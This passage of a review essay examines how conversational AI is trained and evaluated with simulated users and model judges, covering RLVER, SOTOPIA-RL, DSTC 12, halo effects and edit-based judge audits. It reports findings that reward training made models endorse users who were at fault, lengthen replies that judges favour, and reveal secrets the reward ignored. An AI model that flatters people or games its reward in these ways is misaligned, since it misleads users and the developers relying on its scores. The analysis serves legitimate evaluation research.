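Zhang and colleagues report that this score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understanding, accepting and sincere a helper is. The questionnaire ratings came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than a client. The model read the inner thoughts it had written for the simulated person and rated how well they matched 12 statements from the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 with the quality of the dialogue, which DeepSeek-V3 rated too, using three criteria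 that another model had written.

Both figures therefore mainly show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself. Even so, *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes the scores as calibrated against human relationship scales, though it also warns that a simulated person may not react as a real one would. When three other models played the simulated people, the rankings of ten chatbots correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 across pairs of simulators. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to DeepSeek-V3, but they could still reflect a bias the models share.

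In the one check that involved people, four annotators read 100 points in conversations and decided whether the person's mood should rise or fall. SAGE agreed with individual annotators 85% of the time and with their majority 90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. The simulation therefore predicts well whether observers expect a mood to rise or fall. The check didn't cover the size of the change or the final score used in training, and the annotators were not the people being comforted.

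### RLVER: training on the simulated mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned SAGE into a training environment. Qwen2.5-7B talked with simulated people based on 500 profiles, and the reward was the final emotion score divided by 100. The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change of mood through set reasoning steps, but there is no check that a real person would feel the same way.

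The researchers trained the model with either GRPO or an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Some versions wrote out their reasoning before each reply and others did not. The table shows average emotion scores in new conversations. The last column is for stricter simulated people, who reveal less about what they want and respond well only if the chatbot addresses it.

| Version | Emotional support | Everyday chat | Emotional support, stricter people |
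|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 37.8 | none given |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 62.1 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 49.2 | none given |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 53.0 | none given |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, and hardly lost any ability in mathematics. It scored about 20 points lower with the stricter simulated people. According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinary simulated people may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't address their goal, so part of the gain could come from such encouragement. Training with the stricter people did not solve this, as the resulting model scored 44.7 with them, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the ordinary ones. This may be because an inexperienced model seldom earned a reward to learn from.

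All the evidence for greater empathy in the 2025 preprint comes from simulated people or model judges. It includes no reports from real people that they felt better after talking to the trained model. SAGE also simulated the people in everyday chat. A model judge rated five abilities, including empathic depth and solution crafting, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the support strategies in each reply. The researchers checked whether the gains came simply from longer replies, a common form of exploitation, and found that they did not.

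The reward also depends only on the person's mood when the conversation ends. A simulated version of the bereaved woman could therefore give the airline's reply a high score before she found out that she didn't need a second ticket.

### A test on people who were in the wrong

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested RLVER's method outside the simulator. They noticed that 24.6% of RLVER's training profiles describe people who secretly want validation. That figure matches the combined share of two groups in RLVER's list of 500 profiles, the 66 people who want to hear that they were not at fault and the 57 who want praise for what they did.

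The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with between 0% and 50% of such people. They then had each version reply to 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, including 500 in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault. Two model judges marked whether each reply told the poster that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people labelled 150 replies, and on the 132 where they agreed, the model judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

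The untrained model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the training mix raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking to be told if they were wrong hardly helped writers. According to one of the judges, in versions trained with at least 24.6% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they made this request and by 13 points when they asked for nothing.

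Such a rise could mean that the model had become worse at recognising fault, or only that it had become readier to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of not-at-fault writers the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault writers it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes the two groups, and a lower c means it endorses writers more readily. For the untrained model, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. If both shares rose by 14 percentage points, to 0.75 and 0.48, d′ would be 0.72 and c would be −0.31.

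The real results followed this pattern. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the judge, while d′ did not fall. The trained model was still about as good at distinguishing people who were at fault from those who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more often.

The original RLVER models show the same effect, but smaller. When at-fault writers asked for honesty, the model trained with GRPO endorsed them 3 to 6 points more often than its base model did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because a released model can differ from its base in several ways.

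A simulated person who wants validation and feels better after getting it may be reacting realistically. A reward that accurately measures how pleased someone is can still train the model to withhold something they need to hear. Simulating people's moods more accurately would not prevent this failure, which is different from the one in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment.

Tests of warmth did not reveal the change either. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence scored by a model, the untrained version got 50.3 and the 15 trained versions got between 48 and 58, but their scores did not consistently rise or fall with the share of validation-seekers. These modest differences also give some reason to doubt that a large gain in SAGE carries over to other tests, although the trained versions were trained with a different simulator from RLVER's models and may have had less training.

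### SOTOPIA-RL: credit for each utterance

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained models to reach social goals in SOTOPIA's role-played conversations. A single score for a whole conversation says little about which remarks helped, so they built their reward in several steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in a set of conversations. A judge then scores how far each character reached its goal.
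2. With the whole conversation in view, GPT-4o gives each utterance a credit between 0 and 1. The utterance's reward is the conversation's score multiplied by this credit. If the score is 8 and the credit 0.5, the reward is 4.
3. GPT-4o does the same for the relationship between the characters and for the knowledge gained. The researchers rescale each set of rewards to run from 0 to 1 and average the three.
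4. A separate reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to and including the utterance.
5. Qwen2.5-7B first imitates GPT-4o's conversations. GRPO then trains it one utterance at a time, with the reward model scoring its attempts.

Crediting utterances after the conversation ends makes sense, because the value of a remark often depends on what follows. In a check on 20 conversations, GPT-4o's credits correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four annotators, whose credits correlated with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93. The table shows how reward design affected GPT-4o's goal-completion scores on the hard scenarios.

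| Reward | Goal score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Goal, same reward for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal, with credits that must add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Goal, with independent credits | 7.21 |
| Relationship only, with independent credits | 7.24 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
| The same three, with goal counted twice | 7.05 |
| The same three and believability | 6.30 |

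The difference between 5.61 and 7.21 is good evidence that crediting individual utterances matters. Rewarding more dimensions helps less consistently. The best version gives three dimensions equal weight, but counting the goal twice scored lower than rewarding the goal alone, and adding believability scored lower than imitation.

### Do more dimensions prevent exploitation?

Yu and colleagues argue that scoring several dimensions makes the reward harder to exploit. They show that five different judges all scored the version trained on three dimensions higher than the version trained only on the goal, by between 0.56 and 0.90 points. It also did better with each of five conversation partners, though by only 0.10 points when the partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also had people score 28 conversations for each version. SOTOPIA-π in the table is an earlier training method.

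| Version | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Difference | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

People and GPT-4o both rated the goal-only version higher than SOTOPIA-π, by similar amounts (0.39 and 0.37 points). When the researchers added the other two dimensions, GPT-4o's ratings rose by another 0.60 points and people's by 0.09. The correlation also rose, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o became more generous relative to people.

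The human sample is too small to confirm that adding dimensions reduces exploitation. If scores for individual conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 28 scores each has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true gain could be zero or as large as the gain in GPT-4o's scores. Agreement among five model judges doesn't make up for the lack of human confirmation.

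The average utterance also grew from 37 words after imitation to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with all three rewards. Conversations grew from an average of 14.4 turns after imitation to 19.6, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present the greater length as a sign of richer engagement. It may be, but length was also one of the habits that earned high scores in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Having people compare conversations of similar length would help tell these explanations apart.

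The model also scored worse on keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Across all scenarios, its score for secrets, where 0 is perfect, was −0.06 when trained with the goal reward and −0.61 when trained with all three dimensions. Confiding in someone can improve a relationship and give the other person a reason to share information in return, so the added rewards may have encouraged it. GPT-4 was a poor judge of secrets in the original SOTOPIA study, so people would need to read the conversations to confirm the decline. If the decline is real, adding dimensions to the reward shifted the problem to a quality it still didn't cover.

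### Whether people confirmed the improvement

The table sets each project's main gain beside the human evidence for it.

| Project | Change in the model judge's or simulator's score | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* | Reward rose to 1.4 or 1.8 out of 2 | Share of comparisons won fell from 36.5% to 0% |
| RLVER | Emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 | No human ratings of the trained models |
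| SOTOPIA-RL, compared with SOTOPIA-π | Goal score rose from 6.84 to 7.81 | Goal score rose from 5.41 to 5.89 |

People flatly contradicted the judge's scores in the first project and partly supported them in the third. The projects differ in too many ways to show why. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge no larger than the model it was training, while Yu and colleagues based their reward on a much stronger model that was given the ending of each conversation. Yu and colleagues also started from a model already trained to imitate good conversations. Changing only the judge would show how much a stronger one helps.

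Both projects compared finished models, so their human ratings can't show when the judge's scores stopped being informative. Replies may have improved at first and deteriorated only later. Researchers could find out by saving copies of a model throughout training and having people compare the copies' replies blind. If people stop preferring the later copies while the judge's score keeps rising, developers should stop training at that point or change the reward.

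## Whether separate scores measure separate qualities

Yu and colleagues' case for building a reward from three scores instead of one holds only if the scores measure different things. If a judge gives the airline's reply 4 for empathy, 4 for planning and 4 for information, it may have assessed three qualities, or all three scores may reflect a single favorable impression of the reply. In the second case, the planning score would be high even though nobody corrected the woman's false belief about her ticket.

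### Ten scores for the same chats

The twelfth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC 12) included a competition to predict how people rated each conversation on ten dimensions. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and results. Undergraduates chatted with six chatbots for roughly 15 turns each, on topics such as finding an apartment or something that was bothering them, and then filled in a survey. Entrants had to use open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest judges. The organisers also entered a baseline, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave all ten scores in response to a single prompt.

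The table shows the rank correlations between predicted scores and people's ratings on the 120 test conversations.

| Dimension | What people rated | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | How repetitive the chatbot was | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Overall | How the conversation was | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | Whether replies addressed the context | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
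| Curiosity | How much it tried to get to know the user | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Talent | Whether it seemed talented | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | Whether it seemed capable | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | Whether it had genuine empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Proactivity | Whether it moved the conversation along different topics | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | Whether it seemed skilled | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
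| Trust | Whether it seemed trustworthy | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The organisers ranked the entries by average correlation but ignored the signs, because some entrants might have scored a dimension backwards. The baseline came first with 0.168, ahead of Team 1 (0.150) and Team 2 (0.136). If the signs are included, the baseline still leads with 0.12, but Team 2 (0.09) overtakes Team 1 (0.06). Team 1 placed second partly because of its scores on the "skill" dimension, which were negatively correlated with people's scores.

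Mendonça and colleagues write that most of the correlations were statistically significant. But with 120 conversations, a correlation must be at least about 0.18 above or below zero to be significant by the usual test, and only ten of the thirty meet that threshold. The baseline's true correlation could range from about −0.12 to 0.24 for empathy, and from about 0.22 to 0.52 for overall quality. So the baseline was probably better at predicting overall quality than empathy, but the order of the lower rows is mostly due to chance.

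The human ratings had problems too. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, which describes one team's entries, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) report that only one person rated each conversation and that the scales changed between the training and test data. In the training data, several dimensions ran from 0 to 100, yet most scores lay between 6 and 10, which suggests that someone had combined ratings from two scales. In the test data, the same dimensions ran from 1 to 10. The change in scale could have misled models trained on the scores, but it can't explain the baseline's results, because the baseline only followed a prompt and a rank correlation doesn't depend on the scale. Noise from single ratings explains little of the result for empathy. If half the variance in people's empathy ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise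 the baseline's correlation only from 0.06 to 0.09.

People and the baseline answered different questions, which may matter more. People rated curiosity by how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, while the baseline was prompted to rate whether the chatbot explored the topic further. For proactivity, people considered whether the chatbot moved between topics, while the baseline was prompted to consider whether it anticipated the user's needs. The baseline's prompt also defined skill and talent in almost the same words, both as providing accurate and relevant information, so a judge that followed it would give the two nearly identical scores.

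Elizabeth and colleagues' best entry, which took second place, used a separate prompt for each dimension. It did no better on empathy (−0.08), though it scored that dimension with a different small model, which was given only the last 40% of each conversation.

All the automatic methods favoured Mistral relative to the other chatbots, while people ranked it significantly lower. The organisers could not explain this, but Mendonça and colleagues think it is probably why correlations fell so much between the development and test data. Some feature of Mistral's style may have raised its scores on many dimensions at once. Recalculating the table without Mistral would show how much of the disagreement comes from this chatbot.

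These results are consistent with all ten of the baseline's scores reflecting a single impression, but they don't establish it. Suppose that impression correlated at 0.38 with people's overall ratings. If people's empathy ratings correlated at 0.17 with their overall ratings, and the impression had no other connection with empathy, its expected correlation with those empathy ratings would be 0.38 × 0.17, or 0.06. A judge with a separate but mistaken idea of empathy could produce the same figure. Distinguishing these explanations requires the correlations among the judge's scores and among people's ratings, and the overview gives neither.

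### Average empathy and its parts

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about empathy in *From Measurement to Expertise*. They had GPT-4 classify chatbots' messages from Suh and colleagues' SENSE-7 study as empathetic or not, then compared its answers with the users' ratings on each of seven dimensions of empathy and with the average of all seven. Accuracy and F1 were highest for the average. Shayegani and colleagues infer that language models understand empathy in general but lack a detailed grasp of its dimensions.

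The result is weak evidence for that, because GPT-4 answered only one general question and was not asked to tell the dimensions apart.

An average is also easier to match than its parts. If a judge's score correlates equally, at r, with each of k ratings, and the ratings correlate with one another at ρ on average, then

correlation with the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Suh and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the seven dimensions, which corresponds to an average correlation between dimensions (ρ) of about 0.69. The correlation with the average would then be about 17% higher than with any single dimension, because averaging cancels out some of the noise in the separate ratings. GPT-4's results are reported as accuracy and F1 rather than correlations, but averaging should help in much the same way. Even without a judge, the users' own satisfaction ratings correlated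 more strongly with average empathy (0.64) than with any one of the seven dimensions.

The study's reward models also don't show whether separate scores measure separate qualities. The general model, which the researchers trained to predict average empathy, correlated at 0.43 with users' ratings, and GPT-4o reached at most 0.37 as a prompted judge, but both gave each conversation a single empathy score. A better test would be to have a judge score each dimension separately and then check whether its score for, say, understanding the user's feelings matches users' ratings of that dimension more closely than their ratings of the others.

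### Halo and true correlation

Halo is the part of the correlation between a rater's separate scores that comes from a general impression and not from the items themselves. Scores can also be correlated because good conversations are often good in several ways. For example, an airline agent who realises that a customer must fly tomorrow is more likely both to acknowledge the pressure she is under and to tell her that she can change her ticket. Even a judge without halo should therefore give related scores for empathy and information.

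Suppose each score is the true quality, plus a general impression that is the same for every quality, plus an independent error. If the true qualities have equal variances, the correlation between two scores is

r = (C + V_G) / (V_Q + V_G + V_E)

where C is the covariance of the two true qualities, V_Q is the variance of each, V_G is the variance of the general impression and V_E is the variance of the error. Take V_Q as 1 and C as 0.5. A perfect judge, with no halo and no error, has a correlation of 0.5 between its scores. A judge with V_G and V_E both at 0.25 has a correlation of 0.75/1.5, which is also 0.5. The correlation alone therefore can't distinguish the perfect judge from the one with halo.

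The same problem affects some of the evidence that judges mix up criteria. In their position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that models often conflate distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one may partly reflect the other. The paper has no new data, and this claim rests mainly on two earlier studies. One is *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, in which Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) report that models confuse criteria when they evaluate text. They drew up a clear classification of 11 common criteria to rule out vague wording as the cause.

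The other study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), examined how GPT-4o scored chatbot replies on five criteria. It used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many scores. A score's loading on a factor shows how closely the score is related to that factor.

| Criterion | Loading on "quality" | Loading on "accuracy" | Loading on "brevity" |
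|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the loadings of two criteria on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between them. It is about 0.81 for correctness and style, 0.18 for correctness and safety, and close to zero for correctness and conciseness. GPT-4o's five scores therefore did not all reflect a single overall impression. But its scores for correctness and style were nearly interchangeable, which is worrying because a wrong answer can be well written. Stronger chatbots may simply produce replies that are both more correct and better written, and the factor analysis includes no independent ratings that could distinguish this from a halo effect. The low correlation between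 correctness and safety doesn't prove that GPT-4o could tell the two apart, since it could result from nearly all the replies being safe.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, also check the overall verdict by measuring how much of it the judge's rubric explains. They treat the unexplained part as a sign that the judge has departed from the rubric.

### An audit of halo in essay scoring

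Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from true correlation and compared LLM judges with trained people. The study used student essays rather than conversations, but the same problem arises because a good writer usually does well on several criteria. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on five competencies. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

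The analysis first predicts each score with a many-facet Rasch model, which, leaving out a small term for the repeats, is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that an essay gets score level k, θ is the essay's overall quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the competency, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge's residuals for an essay are positive on all five competencies, the judge scored that essay higher than its estimated quality warrants. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals for different competencies.

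The judges' original scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but after this correction the residuals correlated at 0.26 on average (range 0.15 to 0.49). Most of the apparent halo in the original scores may therefore reflect real differences between writers. The correction is imperfect because the model gives each essay only one overall quality. If some essays have better grammar and vocabulary than argument, the residuals for grammar and vocabulary will correlate even without halo.

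The planned comparison with people used two sets of English essays scored by trained raters. The raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, averaging 0.148. The judges' average was 0.116 higher, just over the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set. But the judges and raters had scored different essays in different languages, with different rubrics.

Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays that the human raters scored, and analysed all the scores together. The table shows the halo values.

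| Raters | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| Judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and on the first set none showed more than the less halo-prone rater. Sunkavalli concludes that no credible evidence shows judges to be more prone to halo than trained people, but he considers the question unresolved, partly because he added this check after he knew the result of the first comparison.

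The human values in particular need caution. The same two people had halo between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when he analysed them with the judges'. This is probably because the joint analysis estimated each essay's quality from the scores of 11 judges and only two people, so the estimate mostly reflected the judges' opinion. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every criterion, and the method would count this disagreement as halo. Giving the human and model raters equal weight in the estimate would show whether the judges still have less halo than the people.

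The audit and the sceptics' evidence are compatible. Judges can mix up criteria and still show no more halo than trained people, whose scores also overlap, as the communication experts' ratings of empathy did in Kumar and colleagues' study. The audit weakens the claim that only language models have this problem, but it does not make the separate scores safe to use. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot plans badly needs a distinct planning score, whether or not people could provide one.

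### Scoring one quality at a time

Scoring each quality with a separate prompt is a common precaution against halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, citing research on halo in human raters that goes back to 1920. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 essays with six inexpensive judges. Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

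When a model writes five scores in one answer, the earlier scores can influence the later ones, which may explain why separate calls help. But separate calls can't prevent a judge from forming the same impression each time it reads the essay. Lower correlations also don't by themselves show that the scores are more valid, since adding random noise to each score would lower them too. The test measured only how the scores relate to each other, so we still need to check whether each one moved closer to people's scores for the same competency.

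### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A metric can correlate highly with people's ratings of a quality without measuring that quality. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found that some of the high correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings of summaries were spurious. A metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary can seem to measure fluency, although fluency doesn't depend on using those particular words. If fluent summaries also tend to have the right content, the metric will correlate with fluency ratings because it responds to content.

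In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a method for detecting this problem, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several qualities (traits) with at least two methods and calculate the correlations between all the scores. The table shows an invented example in which trained people and a language model score the same conversations on the three groups of qualities.

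| | People: emotional | People: planning | People: informational | Judge: emotional | Judge: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: planning | 0.40 | | | | |
| People: informational | 0.25 | 0.45 | | | |
| Judge: emotional | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Judge: planning | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.75 | |
| Judge: informational | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The three values in bold are the validity correlations, which compare the judge's score for a quality with people's score for the same quality. A valid set of scores should meet three criteria:

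1. Each validity correlation is clearly above zero.
2. It is higher than the correlations between that quality and a different quality measured by the other method.
3. It is higher than the correlations between that quality and a different quality measured by the same method.

All three qualities in the example meet the first criterion if the sample is large enough. A study that reported only the bold values would probably conclude that the judge could score all three.

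The judge's informational score also meets the other two criteria. Its validity correlation is 0.65, while the next highest correlation involving informational quality is 0.55.

The judge's emotional score meets the second criterion, since its correlation with people's emotional score, 0.60, is higher than 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.35. The score therefore gives some indication of which conversations are more comforting. It fails the third criterion because it correlates more strongly with the judge's planning score, at 0.75, than with people's emotional score.

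The model's planning score correlates more strongly with people's emotional score (0.50) than with their planning score (0.45), so a developer who used it to improve planning might make the chatbot warmer instead.

If a judge reported one impression as three separate scores, those scores would correlate almost perfectly with one another, and their correlations with people's scores would form three nearly identical rows. If people's scores also had a strong halo effect, the correlations between different qualities would rise across the whole table. The matrix would then show that the qualities are hard to separate with these two methods, but not which method caused the problem.

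Some evidence on conversation judges provides part of such a matrix. In He and colleagues' games, for example, a judge's scores for keeping secrets correlated much more strongly with tests of related abilities than with tests of general ability. A full matrix would also compare the secret-keeping scores with the judge's scores for goals and relationships in the same games.

### The matrix in use: simulated personas

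Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the matrix to language models playing a given person. Their traits were six facets of personality, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, and they measured each facet in three ways:

- The simulated person rated itself on a questionnaire.
- It chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option had a fixed score.
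- It answered open questions about its behaviour, and a model judge scored the answers.

The researchers simulated 75 well-known real people and fictional characters, using four models and five ways of describing the person. Each of the 20 combinations provided 18 tests, one for each of six facets with each of three pairs of methods, making 360 in all. The validity correlation, which compares two methods' scores for the same facet, was significantly above zero in 99% of tests. It exceeded the correlations with other facets measured by the other method in 79% of tests, and those with other facets measured by the same method in 71%. It met all three criteria in 68%. Results were similar for people simulated from anonymous conversations with chatbots, where 75% of tests met all three criteria in one collection and 63% did in another.

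Checking the validity correlations alone would have missed the fall from 99% to 68%. The failures were concentrated in particular facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria in every test, but creative imagination met the second in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result for creative imagination partly to effects of the measurement methods. The choice of facets may also contribute. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to the broader trait of open-mindedness, and related facets are harder to tell apart than respectfulness and volatility. Similarly, a judge may fail to separate feeling "validated" from feeling "affirmed" because the two words name the same quality. It is a more serious problem if a judge can't separate comfort from correct information.

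All three measurements came from the same simulated person, so a model's general style could make them agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a test of consistency, not of how faithfully the model imitates a real person. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also uses the matrix, and relies mainly on human ratings to check behaviour because model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

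Using a second model judge as the second method would have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes how correlated errors undermine panels of model judges, and two judges that both score warmth as planning would produce a high validity correlation for planning. The methods should differ in ways that make a shared error unlikely. For the airline's conversations, a program could check the informational quality against the booking record, and customers could rate how well the agent acknowledged their feelings. Planning has no such obvious record, but researchers could edit an agent's plan and see which scores change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this causal test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

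## A test that changes one quality of a conversation at a time

Correlations can't explain why two scores rise and fall together, because conversations differ in many ways at once. Editing a conversation avoids this problem. If researchers delete only an agent's apology and the judge's empathy score consistently falls, the missing apology must be the cause. Chen and colleagues built a test that uses such edits to measure whether a judge changes its verdict when an edit alters the judged quality and keeps it otherwise.

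### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Chen and colleagues sort edits by whether they change the correct verdict, not by how much text they change. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Making the claim's style more formal doesn't change the correct verdict, even if half the words change, but replacing "some" with "all" can turn a sound claim into an overstated one. An edit's effect also depends on the quality being judged, since a more formal style would matter when judging warmth.

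The test produces two shares:

S = harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same / all harmless edits

R = quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes / all quality-changing edits

S is the judge's invariance. R is its construct sensitivity, "construct" being the psychologists' term for the quality that a test aims to measure.

If an audit uses only harmless edits or only damaging ones, a judge can get a perfect result without assessing the claims. A judge that calls every claim acceptable would keep its verdict after all of 100 harmless edits and 100 edits that overstate a claim. Its S, the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, would be 1, which is a perfect result in an audit that uses only harmless edits. Its R, the share of damaging edits after which the verdict changes, would be 0. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have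 an S of 0 and an R of 1, so it would look perfect in an audit that used only damaging edits.

Both judges average 0.5 across the two numbers. Any judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit has this average, so a pass mark above 0.5 would exclude all such judges. Chen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. But an average still hides differences that matter to a user. A judge with an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.35 has the same average as one with 0.65 on both. The first seldom reacts to harmless edits but misses most faults, while the second catches more faults but changes its verdict after about a third of harmless edits.

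R and S also depend on how large a difference counts as a change of verdict. Requiring a smaller difference raises R and reduces S. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade, converted the grades into verdicts with their own cut-off, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

The test items were single sentences from scientific writing, each with its evidence, rather than conversations. One model edited the sentences, and a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then read each of the 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits designed to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 designed to be harmless.

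On average, the seven judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) and 31.9% of the overstatements (a construct sensitivity of 0.319). They responded to the quality but missed about two thirds of the changes in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. All seven are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

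The invariance figure of 0.945 probably makes the judges look more reliable than they are. The annotators could not agree on whether adding detail or longer wording changed a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped those edits. That left only changes of format, style and word order, so the figure doesn't show whether extra length would sway these judges.

The overstatements fall into two groups. Scope edits make a claim cover more situations, while strength edits make it more certain or emphatic about the same situations. The table shows how often each type changed the verdict.

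| Edit | Group | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Turning one observation into a general property | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widening the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Dropping the conditions of the observation | Strength | 0.379 |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 0.235 |
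| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 0.210 |

Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The groups overlap, since judges reacted to dropped conditions, a strength edit, more often than to two of the scope edits. Chen and colleagues also found that another grouping, chosen after they had seen the results, fitted the data slightly better. The differences between individual edits are therefore better supported than the theory about scope and strength. Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when someone tells a model to be accurate, but they did not run that experiment.

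An airline agent who writes "there is no fee" when the policy supports only "there may be no fee" has overstated the policy by dropping a hedge. A judge that easily catches a wrong flight number could still miss this.

### Edits to summaries, transcripts and chats

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured a judge's sensitivity in this way. Having people decide what each edit changed is an advance, but others had already combined harmless and damaging edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes both kinds, including edits to long transcripts of agents at work.

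*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool and uses it to test three judges on chats of several turns from MT-Bench. Harmless edits changed 2% to 12% of the scores, and the judges lowered their scores after 47% to 69% of the damaging edits. These judges seem more sensitive than the seven that Chen and colleagues tested, but the counting method favours them. In the run that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, a harmless edit counts as changing the score only if the score moves by more than one point out of ten, while any fall counts as detecting damage, so some of the detections may be random variation.

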